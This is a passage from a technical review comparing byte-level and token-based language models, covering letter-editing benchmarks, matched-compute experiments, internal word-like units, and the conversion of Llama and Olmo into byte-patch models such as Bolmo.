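| Inserting letters | 17.3 | 99.7 | 31.5 | 99.8 |
| Deleting letters | 24.1 | 99.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Substituting letters | 17.2 | 99.5 | 32.0 | 100.0 |
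| Swapping letters | 4.0 | 99.5 | 18.0 | 100.0 |
| Inserting letters, random strings | 79.4 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Swapping letters, random strings | 59.3 | 99.9 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| Inserting words | 97.6 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Swapping words | 94.2 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

Extra computation doesn't account for this. By the estimate C ≈ 6pn, the largest token-based model used about eight times as much training computation as the smallest byte-level one, but it still inserted letters correctly in fewer than a third of words.

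The original CUTE study left open whether token-based models edit real words badly because the tokens are long or because the models tend to produce familiar words. The byte-level models have also learned the real words, and after fine-tuning they edit them as reliably as random strings. Familiarity is therefore not enough to cause the errors. The token-based models fail where long tokens obscure the individual letters, and the removal prediction holds for letter editing if the model has been fine-tuned on it.

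The advantage extends to reading text in pictures. Wang and colleagues connected both kinds of model to the same image encoder and trained them to answer questions about images. On OCRBench, which includes copying out handwriting and nonsense strings, the byte-level models led at all five sizes, scoring 42.4% against 34.7% at the largest. Neither kind of model receives the picture through a tokenizer, so the benefit may arise when the model writes its answer letter by letter. Neither kind was consistently ahead on tests of general picture understanding.

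### General tasks and the extra computation

The byte-level models also did slightly better on general questions. Over 21 sets of tasks, they averaged 47.5% against 46.7% at the smallest size and 58.6% against 56.8% at the largest, where they led on 17 of the 21. Some larger leads held at every size, such as one of four to five points on HellaSwag, where the Byte Latent Transformer also beat its baseline.

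Extra computation could explain the byte-level model's lead, because the model runs its layers about four and a half times as often for the same text. Taken alone, the lead would count against the invariance prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with a looped token-based model. It passes the text through its stack of layers four times, feeding the result of each pass into the next, so it computes more without more parameters. The looped models closed most of the gap in bits per byte, and at every size they answered more of the general questions correctly than the ordinary byte-level models. The lead on general tasks seems to come from extra computation rather than from seeing letters. When Wang and colleagues trained token-based and byte-level models with the same amount of computation, the token-based models predicted text better at every budget tested.

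The recipe may have favoured byte-level models in other ways. Averaging four bytes at a time lets a model train on 1.9 times as much text in the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues describe the amount of text as approximately matched, but they calculated it for ordinary training, so the byte-level models may have trained on nearly twice as much text as the token-based ones. The extra vectors and the averaging also improve token-based models, though less, and the token-based models in the main comparison had neither.

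Without such help, flat byte models do slightly worse than token-based ones. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained plain transformers with 717 million parameters on the same amount of text. The token-based model averaged 46.2% on seven general tests, and the byte-level model averaged 44.2% even though it used more computation. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) presents another patch model but also tests a flat byte model with 1.3 billion parameters, which used about six times as much training computation as a token-based model. The two scored within the margin of error of each other on HellaSwag and the ARC questions, but on trivia questions the flat model scored 21.4% and the token-based model 26.3%.

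Lee and colleagues found that the computational disadvantage of bytes shrinks as models improve. A byte-level model needed 7.9 times as much training computation as a token-based one to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. They project that the two would perform equally well at about 1.3 · 10²² training operations, several times the largest amount they tried. At the sizes tested so far, switching from tokens to bytes raises or lowers average general scores by about two points, depending on the training recipe.

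### Word-like units inside a flat model

If tokens help a model learn, a flat byte model may be building something similar internally. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 28-layer byte model with a billion parameters.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing an instruction and two copies of a phrase, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". They recorded which letters of the first copy the model attended to as it predicted each letter of the second. In the middle layers, attention gathered at a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position while predicting several letters in a row. If it had been copying letter by letter, its attention would have moved forward one letter at a time. The same pattern appeared when the researchers removed the spaces, so the model wasn't just using them as markers.

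The finding rests on ten phrases made up entirely of five-letter words, and the model's input includes a learned vector for each string of five bytes. At the "n" of "ocean", that vector stands for the whole word, while one letter earlier it stands for a string that straddles two words. Attention may gather at word ends partly because the input already identifies the whole word there. Testing longer and shorter words, or a model without these vectors, would show how much of the pattern the network creates by itself.

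Attention shows where a model looks but not whether what it finds there is sufficient. For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues therefore forced some layers to work on groups of bytes, without any retraining. The patches start at hard-to-predict bytes, much as in the Byte Latent Transformer, and average about four bytes. For a patch P, the program averages the vectors hᵢ that the earlier layers have computed for its bytes:

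z = (1/|P|) · Σ hᵢ

The chosen layers then process only these averages. Afterwards, the program adds the change Δ that they made to a patch back to the single bytes:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Δ

Each byte receives the change from the latest patch that is complete at that point, since the model must not look ahead.

With pooling in layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, the byte-level model's scores stayed close to normal on CUTE, exam questions and questions about pictures. Its scores fell when pooling started in earlier layers. A token-based model of the same size lost much of its performance wherever the pooling took place. The byte-level model's late layers can evidently work on coarser units, which fits Edman and Fraser's finding that word-level layers reduce performance least when they come late in the network and training is mixed.

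But this is weaker evidence for word-like units than it first appears. Each byte keeps its vector hᵢ from the first 20 layers, so the letters remain available throughout. Also, only the prompt is grouped into patches, and the model writes its answer one byte at a time. The comparison with the token-based model is uneven too. Four bytes are roughly a short word, whereas four tokens are about 18 bytes, or several words, so pooling four tokens loses much more information. A fairer control would pool four bytes at a time at arbitrary places in the text. If that did as little harm, the boundaries would not matter, and the experiment would show only that neighbouring bytes have similar vectors late in the network.

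Prediction difficulty gives a third kind of evidence. For the byte-level model, 56.6% of bytes are easy to predict, at less than 0.1 bits each, and the difficulty is concentrated in a small share of the rest. When Wang and colleagues averaged the difficulty of the bytes within each of a tokenizer's tokens, the distribution closely matched that of the token-based model. Averaging over fixed groups of four bytes matched less well. Lee and colleagues independently found that their flat model's uncertainty lines up with the token boundaries of byte-pair encoding.

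This agreement may be due more to English than to the models. After "strawb", the remaining letters are easy to guess, but the next word is not. Byte-pair encoding tends to put boundaries where the next letter is uncertain, and any good predictor of bytes will be less accurate there, even without a representation of the word.

Another result from Lee and colleagues suggests that byte-level models depend on assembling larger pieces. They also trained models to fill in randomly masked symbols instead of continuing a text from left to right, so a byte's neighbours were often missing. With model size and text held equal, using bytes lowered the average score of the masked models by 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 points for the left-to-right models. They hypothesise that left-to-right models can rediscover word pieces from the unbroken text before each byte, and that masking prevents this.

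These experiments, the patch lengths H-Net learned, and the word-level patterns Edman and colleagues traced in ByT5 make it likely that byte-level models group letters into roughly word-sized units. The evidence that they rebuild the tokenizer's own units is weaker, because none of the experiments on the models' internals distinguishes tokens from words or from other short stretches of predictable text.

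### Units and concepts

A word-like unit, in this sense, is a place where a network collects information about neighbouring letters. A person can copy "ocean" from a sign in an unknown language as a single word without knowing what it means. Likewise, the copying experiment would look the same whether a model had a human concept of the ocean, a strange one or none, so it does not show what meaning, if any, the network has collected there.

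The pooling experiment gives a little more evidence about meaning, since the model still answered exam questions. But to compare the concepts of a byte-level and a token-based model, researchers would have to examine both directly. For example, they could check whether words with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, or whether both models separate lying from being mistaken in the same way. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Edman and Fraser made such a comparison.

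If byte-level models form words internally without a tokenizer, the invariance prediction becomes more plausible, because removing the tokenizer would not remove the units that concepts of words could attach to. The test of the prediction would also become weaker, because two models that both use words internally might represent their meanings similarly for that reason. Their similarity would not show how a model without such units would represent meaning.

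## Two small models trained on the same text, one with a tokenizer and one without

The byte-level models of Wang and colleagues used more computation than their token-based counterparts and may have trained on nearly twice as much text. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) kept computation and the amount of text almost equal in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. They trained two models with about 350 million parameters each on the same ten billion bytes of web pages, code and mathematics, in the same order. One model reads patches of four bytes, and the other reads tokens from a BPE vocabulary of 8,000 entries.

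### What the two models share

Both models have the same large network, with 26 layers and 327 million parameters. It runs once per token in the token-based model and once per patch in the byte-level model. Tokens average 3.4 bytes in the test text. The byte-level model's two-layer decoder can use both the large network's output for the earlier patches and the last 64 bytes directly.

Because a patch is about as long as a token, Maliyawala and Lisal could match text, model size and computation all at once, which is impossible with a flat byte model. Pagnoni and colleagues had earlier matched computation for the Byte Latent Transformer, at a much larger scale. Maliyawala and Lisal estimate that their byte-level model needs about 2% more computation per byte in training, but including its patch encoder, which they left out, would raise the figure to nearly 6%.

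The byte-level model still has 4.7% more parameters, because its encoder and decoder are larger than the other model's embedding table. Its own embedding table also started with random values spread 50 times as widely as the other model's, because its training script kept the software's default. The extra parameters should help the byte-level model if they matter at all, but the initialisation may have held it back, and nobody tested its effect. Each model was trained only once, so we don't know how much two runs of the same design would differ.

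### Letters, facts and everyday reasoning

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Some multiple-choice tests have two scores, because a model can choose the answer with the highest total probability or the highest probability per byte. The second method favours short answers less.

| Test | Bytes | Tokens | Significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter tasks, examples in the prompt | 20.8 | 17.8 | none |
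| Letter tasks, after fine-tuning | 53.7 | 40.0 | bytes |
| Factual questions | 7.0 | 16.5 | tokens |
| PIQA, total | 58.9 | 61.4 | tokens |
| PIQA, per byte | 57.6 | 60.3 | tokens |
| ARC easy, total | 44.6 | 49.0 | none |
| ARC easy, per byte | 32.8 | 38.4 | tokens |
| Lambada | 23.6 | 24.0 | none |
| HellaSwag, total | 28.5 | 28.5 | none |
| HellaSwag, per byte | 30.3 | 30.1 | none |

At least one of ten comparisons could easily show a difference by chance, so Maliyawala and Lisal corrected for the number of tests. Only the results on factual questions and fine-tuned letter tasks also pass a stricter 1% threshold.

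The letter tasks include naming the first letter of a word and counting, reversing and sorting letters. (The researchers call this set CharBench, but it is not Uzan and Pinter's benchmark of the same name.) With a few examples in the prompt, the models did about equally badly. After fine-tuning on 200 examples of each task, the byte-level model scored 13.7 points higher. As in the earlier comparisons, access to the letters helped mainly once a model had been trained to use them. The byte-level model still got nearly half the questions wrong, perhaps because its 26 large layers work on patches. Edman and Fraser found that models without patches handle letters best.

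*From Bytes to Ideas* suggests that larger models still need practice. On CUTE, its patch model spelled better than a token-based model with 7.5 billion parameters (97.3% against 91.5%). But on the five letter tasks other than spelling and inverse spelling, the patch model averaged 20.8% and the token-based model 20.4%. The patch model did worse on the word versions of all five tasks, averaging 22.6% against 31.7%, so the Byte Latent Transformer's weakness at deleting words was probably not an isolated result.

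For the factual test, each model wrote a short answer to each of 200 questions. The token-based model got 33 right and the byte-level model got 14. The reported significance level (p = 0.00088) fits only one breakdown of these totals: the token-based model alone got 25 right, the byte-level model alone got six, and both got the same eight. With so few questions, the true gap could be about 4 to 15 percentage points. The test also requires the right wording, so a byte-level model that misspells a partly learned name gets no credit.

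### How unequal context reverses the result on code

The token-based model predicts text better, with 0.916 bits per byte compared with 0.963 for the byte-level model. Its lead is 5.2% overall, 4.9% on ordinary text, 6.1% on mathematics and 9.3% on program code. Maliyawala and Lisal had both models predict the same bytes from the same preceding text.

Scoring the models with other amounts of context changed the result on code. The token-based model trained on sequences of 512 tokens and the byte-level model on 512 patches, or 2,048 bytes. These cover similar amounts of ordinary text, but the tokenizer breaks code into pieces of about two bytes, so 512 tokens cover only about 900 bytes of code.

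| Context allowed on code | Bytes of context, byte-level model | Bytes of context, token-based model | Lead in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text for both | 900 | 900 | tokens, 0.056 |
| At most 1,760 bytes, or 512 tokens | 1,630 | 900 | bytes, 0.015 (not significant) |
| Each model's training length | 1,866 | 900 | bytes, 0.024 |

Longer context makes code easier to predict. A program may define a variable called `total_cost` and use it again 1,500 bytes later. A model with the definition in its context can copy the name, while a model limited to 900 bytes cannot. When each model gets its full training length, the byte-level model scores better because it has twice as much of the program in its context. This comparison alone therefore doesn't show that bytes suit code better than tokens.

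Giving both models 2,048 bytes isn't fair either, because that much code takes 1,154 tokens on average, more than twice as many as the token-based model ever processed at once in training. The token-based model's score worsens from 0.600 to 0.843, which makes the byte-level model appear to lead by 0.174. Even the comparison with equal context isn't perfectly neutral, because it gives the byte-level model less than half its usual context on code. The result on ordinary text is more reliable, since the token-based model led by 0.044 to 0.046 under all four conditions.

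A programming mistake nearly had a similar effect on the Lambada results. The test program mishandled the space before the missing last word and the first character of that word, so the byte-level model scored 29.3% and the token-based model 9.3%. After the correction, both models scored about 24%. Tokens usually include the space before a word, which is probably why the misplaced space lowered the token-based model's score so much.

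### What a 5% lead in bits per byte means

Even with equal context, bits per byte is not a neutral measure, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They consider an untrained model that gives every symbol in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Its score is

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) · log₂ V.

Before training, a model that assigns equal probability to every byte would score log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. A model that does the same with 8,000 tokens averaging 3.4 bytes would score about 13/3.4, or 3.8 bits per byte. The tokenized model's score is less than half the byte-level model's because its vocabulary excludes most random strings of bytes. Training may remove this advantage, and nobody has measured how much of it remains in these two models.

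Lower bits per byte is also weak evidence of greater ability when the tokenizers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo took 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers, and compared their bits per byte with their scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. The correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, and the strongest accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in test scores. Much of that variation was noise, which weakens any correlation.

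They also give a reason to expect a weak link. On a multiple-choice question, the improbability of the correct answer has three parts: whether the model gives one of the listed options at all, which option it chooses, and how it words that option. Accuracy depends only on which option it chooses. In a comparison of 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected whether the model gave a listed option at all. So the 5% lead does not itself show that the token-based model knows or understands more. The factual test is better evidence of that.

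### Why tokens help a model learn

Gigant and colleagues identified reading more text per step as one advantage of tokens. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) shows that this can also help a model that already has a tokenizer. In that study, models with 3 billion parameters processed averages of six neighbouring tokens for the first 30% of training, then single tokens. For the same computation, this method let a model read two and a half times as much text and raised its HellaSwag score from 57.6% to 62.4%. An ordinary model needed 1.8 times as many steps to predict text as well.

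Extra embedding parameters had only a weak effect in the main experiments by Gigant and colleagues, but helped more in a model with 68 million parameters. Averaging the training error per token instead of per byte made almost no difference, and training a byte-level model to predict the whole next token made it worse.

The remaining factor is word boundaries. Marks showing where each token ends helped more than marks showing where it begins, but partly because they reveal what follows. In English, a space can only come after a token has ended, so if a byte has no end mark, the next byte can't be a space. A real token-based model doesn't get this information, because it has to predict where each token ends. When the researchers withheld the end marks at testing, their benefit disappeared, unlike that of the start marks. Numbering positions by token instead of by byte also helped only while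 the model had information about where tokens end.

Gigant and colleagues measured only how well the models predict English text, so their experiments don't test factual knowledge directly. They also added one effect at a time, so they can't say how the effects combine. But their findings narrow down the explanations for the gap between the two 350-million-parameter models. Those models read equal amounts of text for almost equal computation, so the amount of text per step cannot explain the gap. (*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) warns that the usual practice of measuring training data in tokens overlooks how much text each token holds.) The token-based model's embedding table is also small, with 8 million parameters.

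Boundaries remain a plausible cause, because the byte-level model puts them in arbitrary places. Depending on where "Einstein" starts, the patch boundaries may split it as "Eins|tein", "E|inst|ein", "Ei|nste|in" or "Ein|stei|n". The large network has to learn that all four versions refer to the same man.

Slagle's experiments with SpaceByte show how much such arbitrary boundaries can hurt performance. Trained with equal computation, a version with fixed six-byte patches scored 1.112 bits per byte on old English books. Patches that follow word boundaries lowered this to 1.009, and the best token-based model reached 0.989. Aligning the patches with words thus closed more than four-fifths of the gap. On scientific papers and code, the word-aligned version slightly outperformed the token-based model. The 5% deficit of Maliyawala and Lisal's byte-level model may therefore be due largely to its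 fixed patches rather than to reading bytes.

### Slower learning or a lasting gap in knowledge

Maliyawala and Lisal offer a different explanation for the factual gap, which is that a model may need less text to learn a name that it stores as a whole token. They did not test this, and it seems doubtful for a vocabulary of 8,000, which has room for few names. Under either explanation, the byte-level model would just be learning more slowly, so the gap should shrink with more training and disappear in byte-level models with a better recipe.

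The lead in bits per byte did shrink, from 0.113 after two billion bytes to 0.048 after ten billion, though more slowly towards the end. There are no factual scores from the earlier stages. For larger models, the results of Wang and colleagues on two sets of factual questions are more informative. In percent:

| Parameters | Jeopardy, tokens | Jeopardy, bytes | Natural Questions, tokens | Natural Questions, bytes |
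|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 37.3 | 36.8 | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| 400 million | 44.1 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 27.0 |
| 700 million | 46.2 | 48.0 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| 1 billion | 53.1 | 52.8 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| 3 billion | 61.6 | 64.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |

The byte-level models have no consistent disadvantage here, and the largest one leads on both sets. These models only had to rank given answers, which is easier than writing them. They also had extra computation and training aids that the token-based models lacked. Computation alone may not be enough, since the flat byte model in *From Bytes to Ideas* trailed on trivia despite having plenty of it. Restoring some of what tokens provide, such as ready-made vectors for common strings and more text per step, seems to help byte-level models learn facts.

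The factual gap is evidence against the strict invariance prediction, because two models trained on the same text with nearly the same compute acquired different amounts of factual knowledge. But it most likely reflects slower learning by one design of byte-level model with limited compute. It is weak evidence that the input format limits the knowledge a model can acquire, and no evidence that the format changes a model's concepts or values. The format may limit knowledge about the symbols themselves, since Zhang and colleagues report that their converted model did not fully recover the pronunciations and stroke counts of Chinese characters.

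The researchers could try to settle the matter by continuing to train the byte-level model until it predicts text as well as the token-based one, then testing both models on the 200 questions again. If the byte-level model still answered fewer correctly, the input format would be affecting what a model learns from its text as well as how fast it learns.

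## Llama and Olmo converted from tokens to patches of bytes

Maliyawala and Lisal's byte-level model may simply have learned more slowly than the token-based one, since both started from scratch. Byteification avoids this problem by starting from a trained token-based model. Researchers keep its middle layers, which contain most of its parameters, and replace the input and output stages with small networks that read and write bytes. They then train the result further. The middle layers start with what they learned from trillions of tokens, so the byte-level model doesn't have to relearn it.

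This makes conversion a better test of what depends on the input format. If a converted model can no longer answer exam questions that the original could, slow learning is unlikely to be the reason. If it still answers them, the knowledge in its middle layers can't depend on getting input from a token table.

Conversion can show that an error starts at the input, but not how a model would have developed if it had been trained on bytes from the beginning. The middle layers had already formed their concepts during training on tokens.

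### The Byte Latent Transformer started from Llama 3.1

Pagnoni and colleagues tried a simple version of this by copying the layers of Llama 3.1, without the embeddings, into the large network of an 8-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer. They trained the whole model on 220 billion tokens' worth of text, using a learning rate for the copied layers that was a tenth of the rate for the new encoder and decoder. For comparison, they trained the same design from scratch on the same text.

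| Benchmark | From scratch | Converted | Llama 3.1 | Loss in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.2 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 2.6 |
| HumanEval | 7.3 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 3.0 |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 77.4 | 80.7 | 3.3 |
| HellaSwag | 72.2 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 4.6 |
| MBPP | 10.0 | 38.2 | 47.2 | 9.0 |
| ARC, challenge | 38.8 | 45.8 | 55.2 | 9.4 |
| ARC, easy | 66.8 | 66.6 | 83.4 | 16.8 |

On MMLU, the model trained from scratch scores no better than guessing among four answers, while the converted model scores within three points of Llama 3.1. The converted model also beats the main Byte Latent Transformer (57.4), which was trained on more than four times as much text. The conversion evidently preserved most of Llama 3.1's knowledge of exam subjects.

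On the easy ARC questions, however, the converted model does no better than the one trained from scratch. Lost knowledge is probably not the reason, because these are school science questions and the model can still answer harder ones in MMLU. The reason may be how the new outer layers score the possible answers, or it may be the test format, since the MMLU prompts included five worked examples and the ARC prompts included none. Pagnoni and colleagues don't identify a cause, but they expect better results with other training text and settings.

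The comparison also had no control for the further training. Llama 3.1 might have lost some of these points even if it had kept its tokenizer and trained on the same 220 billion tokens. The paper reports no letter-task results for the converted model, so the comparison bears only on the invariance prediction.

### How Bolmo learned to imitate Olmo 3

The research institute Ai2 released a more careful conversion in December 2025. *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) describes two patch models, Bolmo 7B and Bolmo 1B, which Ai2 made from its own token-based models, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 2 1B. Bolmo has a one-layer encoder and a four-layer decoder, with the original model's layers between them.

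The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers froze the middle and trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens of text (43 billion bytes). The aim was to reproduce Olmo 3's behaviour exactly, and each new part had its own target:

- The boundary predictor, which decides where patches end, had to end them where Olmo 3's tokenizer ends its tokens.
- The encoder had to produce a vector for each patch that affects the middle in the same way as the embedding of the corresponding token. The program sent both vectors through the first four layers of the middle and reduced the distance between the results. Comparing the vectors directly, before any layer, worked less well, because two similar vectors can have quite different effects further on.
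- The decoder had to give every patch the probability that Olmo 3 gives the token.

The last target needs some arithmetic, since the decoder predicts single bytes. For a token made up of the bytes b₁ to bₖ, the product of the byte probabilities has to match the token's probability:

P(b₁) · P(b₂ | b₁) · … · P(bₖ, end | b₁ … bₖ₋₁) ≈ P(token)

"End" means the patch stops after the last byte. Without it, the bytes of "berry" would get the combined probability of "berry" and every longer token that begins with those letters.

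In the second stage, the researchers unfroze the middle, so it could start to use the letters, and trained the entire model on 39.3 billion tokens (173 billion bytes). The model learned to predict the next byte of ordinary text instead of copying Olmo 3's probabilities. It still had to place its boundaries where the tokenizer would.

### One byte of lookahead

Bolmo differs from earlier patch models mainly in its boundary predictor. A tokenizer has access to the whole text when it splits it, so it can make "flower" a token in "the flowerbed" and still keep "flowers" in one piece. The predictors of the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net use only the text so far. After "the flower", their input is the same whether "bed" or "s" follows, so they have to end the patch in both cases or in neither.

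Bolmo's predictor may look at the next byte. If eₜ is the encoder's vector for the current byte and eₜ₊₁ the vector for the next, the score for a boundary between them is

Bₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(W₁eₜ₊₁, W₂eₜ)),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is 0 if the two transformed vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

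This works for a prompt, but when the model is generating text, the next byte doesn't exist yet. So the researchers doubled the output vocabulary from 256 to 512 symbols. Each byte has one version that continues the patch and another that ends it, so the decoder predicts the byte and the boundary in one step. A token-based model does much the same when it selects "flower" or "flowers".

The researchers measured how much the lookahead helps by converting Olmo 2 1B in several ways and testing each version after the first stage. They averaged each version's scores over nine tests, including CUTE.

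| Where patches end | Boundary decisions that match the tokenizer, % | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B, unconverted | | 59.3 |
| End of token, copied from the tokenizer | 100 | 57.9 |
| End of token, one byte of lookahead | 99.2 | 55.6 |
| One byte after the end of token, no lookahead | 99.2 | 53.4 |
| End of token, no lookahead | 96.0 | 42.5 |

Without lookahead, a predictor must wait for the next byte to place boundaries correctly, which produces patches such as "flowerb". If it guesses instead, it gets 4% of its decisions wrong, and the average is 15 points lower than with copied boundaries. Even with the best predictor, which is wrong on 0.8% of bytes (roughly once every 30 tokens), the model loses 2.3 points.

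So the inherited middle layers can work without the token table if the new encoder supplies suitable vectors, but they do badly when the text is cut in unfamiliar places. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), which proposes another conversion method, also identifies mismatched boundaries as the central difficulty and gives its boundary predictor one byte of lookahead.

Another Bolmo experiment fits this. The researchers trained versions with longer patches, which run faster, by joining neighbouring tokens. Joining the most frequent pairs, as byte-pair encoding does, worked better than joining tokens that are easy to predict, although predictability had worked better in earlier patch models trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that joining frequent pairs disturbs the pretrained middle of the model least, because it needs the fewest distinct combinations.

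Bolmo therefore changes less than the phrase "byte-level model" suggests. It gives the network access to letters, but its middle layers still process text in nearly the same pieces as Olmo 3. It also keeps embeddings from the original token vocabulary and adds them to its byte vectors, much as the Byte Latent Transformer adds vectors for short strings.

Bolmo's results on general tests therefore can't show that letters alone would supply everything the middle layers need. Showing that would require a version without the embeddings taken from Olmo 3. Those embeddings are less of a problem for interpreting the letter tasks, because Olmo 3 has them too and does much worse on those tasks.

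### General ability and programming

As a control, which the Llama conversion lacked, the researchers continued training Olmo 3 with its tokenizer on 39.3 billion tokens of the same text under the same settings. Any change this model shares with Bolmo is due to the further training, not the switch to bytes.

| Tests | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
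| Other multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Written answers and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |

The control matters most in mathematics. Bolmo scored 6.4 points lower than Olmo 3 as released, but the token-based control also lost 5.5 points, so most of the drop is not evidence that bytes harm calculation. The control probably lost points because the new training text was narrower than the old, and training on it erased some of what the model had learned. In each of the first four rows, the switch to bytes accounts for less than a point.

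The researchers conclude that the remaining gap is largely not specific to byteification. This is true for mathematics, but on the question-answering tests byteification accounts for about half of the loss, although those losses are small.

Scores on some individual tests differed more than the averages did. On trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the control scored 63.1 and Bolmo 56.8 when the models had to write the answer, compared with 86.3 and 84.8 when they could choose from a list. Natural Questions shows the same pattern with smaller gaps of 2.5 points for written answers and 0.7 for multiple choice.

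Maliyawala and Lisal's byte-level model also did very badly on factual questions. Bolmo's trouble can't come from learning facts more slowly, because it inherited them. It can still recognise most of the right answers, so part of the trouble is presumably in writing them out. A token-based model can produce the first half of a surname as a single token, while Bolmo's decoder has to get every letter right.

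The programming average combines the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt with the chance of solving it at least once in sixteen. Bolmo does slightly worse on single attempts, averaging 27.6% across six sets of problems against the control's 29.5%. But its programs are more varied, and over sixteen attempts, available for five of the sets, it averages 56.4% against the control's 47.8%.

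The extra variety may come from the sampling settings rather than the model. Both models used the same temperature, set below one to make probable symbols even more probable, and the same cut-off for improbable symbols. These settings apply to each symbol, so they affect a single choice between thousands of tokens differently from a series of choices between bytes. The researchers didn't vary the settings, and they decline to conclude that byte-level models are inherently more varied.

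Bolmo 1B and Olmo 2 1B have almost identical overall averages (58.2 and 58.3), but only because the averages include CUTE. Without it, they are 58.2 and 59.8. Bolmo 1B's largest loss, from 52.7 to 43.1, is on DROP, which tests arithmetic on facts in a passage and on which ByT5 had done better than its token-based counterpart. There is no control with further training for the 1B model, so it is unknown how much of the decline is due to bytes.

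### Letter tasks, with and without exercises

Ai2 reports that Bolmo 7B improves on Olmo 3 by nearly twenty points on letter tasks. The control reduces this figure a great deal.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |

The training text contained exercises modelled on CUTE: spelling words out, reversing them, and swapping, deleting or substituting their letters. The exercises made up only about 0.04% of the text, and the researchers excluded every word in the CUTE test from them. Yet the token-based model gained 16 points on CUTE after training on the same text. Bolmo gained 21.7, so only 5.7 of those points can be credited to the conversion. On EXECUTE, only 2.4 of Bolmo's 16.5-point gain can be.

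All the exercises were in English, but both models also improved on EXECUTE, which is mostly in other languages. They probably learned what such questions require and how to set out the answer, since they can't have learned the spelling of Hindi or Russian tokens from English words.

Switching to bytes without the exercises had even less effect, and the researchers observed that their models did not pick up letter skills this way in such a short training run. After the imitation stage, when the 1-billion-parameter model already read bytes but its middle was still frozen, it scored 28.8% on CUTE, only slightly above the 27.5% for Olmo 2 1B. After the second stage it reached 60.0%.

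The first of these results is not very surprising, because the imitation stage trains the encoder to pass the middle of the network the same information a token embedding would, and a token embedding contains little information about letters. As in the earlier comparisons, access to the letters helped little until the rest of the network had learned to use them.

The amount of training may also explain why other byte-level models have no advantage over Olmo 3. The researchers ran CUTE on three byte-level models trained from scratch, including the Byte Latent Transformer and a model from Neitemeier and colleagues' line of work. The three models scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, below Olmo 3's 56.9%. Olmo 3 was probably trained on far more text, and the Bolmo team suggests that models acquire letter skills mainly through scale, though byte-level models acquire them sooner.

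Edman and Fraser are more critical of Bolmo's design, and attribute its low score on CUTE to its patches. Nearly all of their 24-layer byte-level models beat it after training on exercises alone, although Bolmo had seen about 21 million tokens of exercises. The design most like Bolmo's also improved little with scale. With four times the parameters and four times the text, it scored only 4.1 points higher than a smaller related model, averaged over both kinds of training.

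The comparison with Bolmo is uneven, however, because those small models had just been trained only on the test's own tasks. When the exercises were diluted with other training data, even the best small model scored well below Bolmo's 78.6%, although exercises still made up a far larger share of its training than of Bolmo's. The flat models' lead over the patch models is better evidence that patches limit Bolmo's performance.

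### Adding post-training by arithmetic

The Bolmo and Olmo 3 models described so far are base models, which continue text but have little training in following requests. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers and a program rewards the good ones. Most of the chatbot behaviour that people argue about takes shape during post-training, so it matters whether that behaviour persists when the input format changes.

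The researchers tested this without post-training Bolmo at all. Every weight in Olmo 3's middle has a counterpart in Bolmo's, so they could take the change that post-training had made to Olmo 3 and add it:

new middle = Bolmo's middle + (post-trained Olmo 3's middle − base Olmo 3's middle)

The encoder and decoder did not change. The trial used a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions. The test was IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

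| | Olmo 3 | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, IFEval | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| Post-trained, or with the difference added | 66.9 | 67.4 |

Adjustments that a model had learned entirely from tokens had the same effect when added to Bolmo, which reads and writes bytes. Adding them also made up the four points by which the base version of Bolmo had trailed.

Ths transfer doesn't always work. Bolmo's outer parts were fitted to the base version of Olmo 3 and contain nothing that corresponds to the token embeddings, so changes to those embeddings can't be carried over. If post-training changes the embeddings and the middle so that each depends on the other, carrying over only the middle will make the model worse. The researchers devised a way to check for this without a byte-level model. They restored the base model's embeddings in various post-trained token-based models and measured how much worse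 each became at predicting a set of assistant conversations.

Performance hardly dropped in many of the models, but it did in others. Larger models tended to lose slightly less. The versions of Olmo 3 trained purely by reinforcement learning barely changed, which fits other findings that this method leaves a model close to its starting point. The successful trial was therefore a favourable case. Ai2 also cautions that the compatibility is "not guaranteed for every model family".

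### What the shared middle can show

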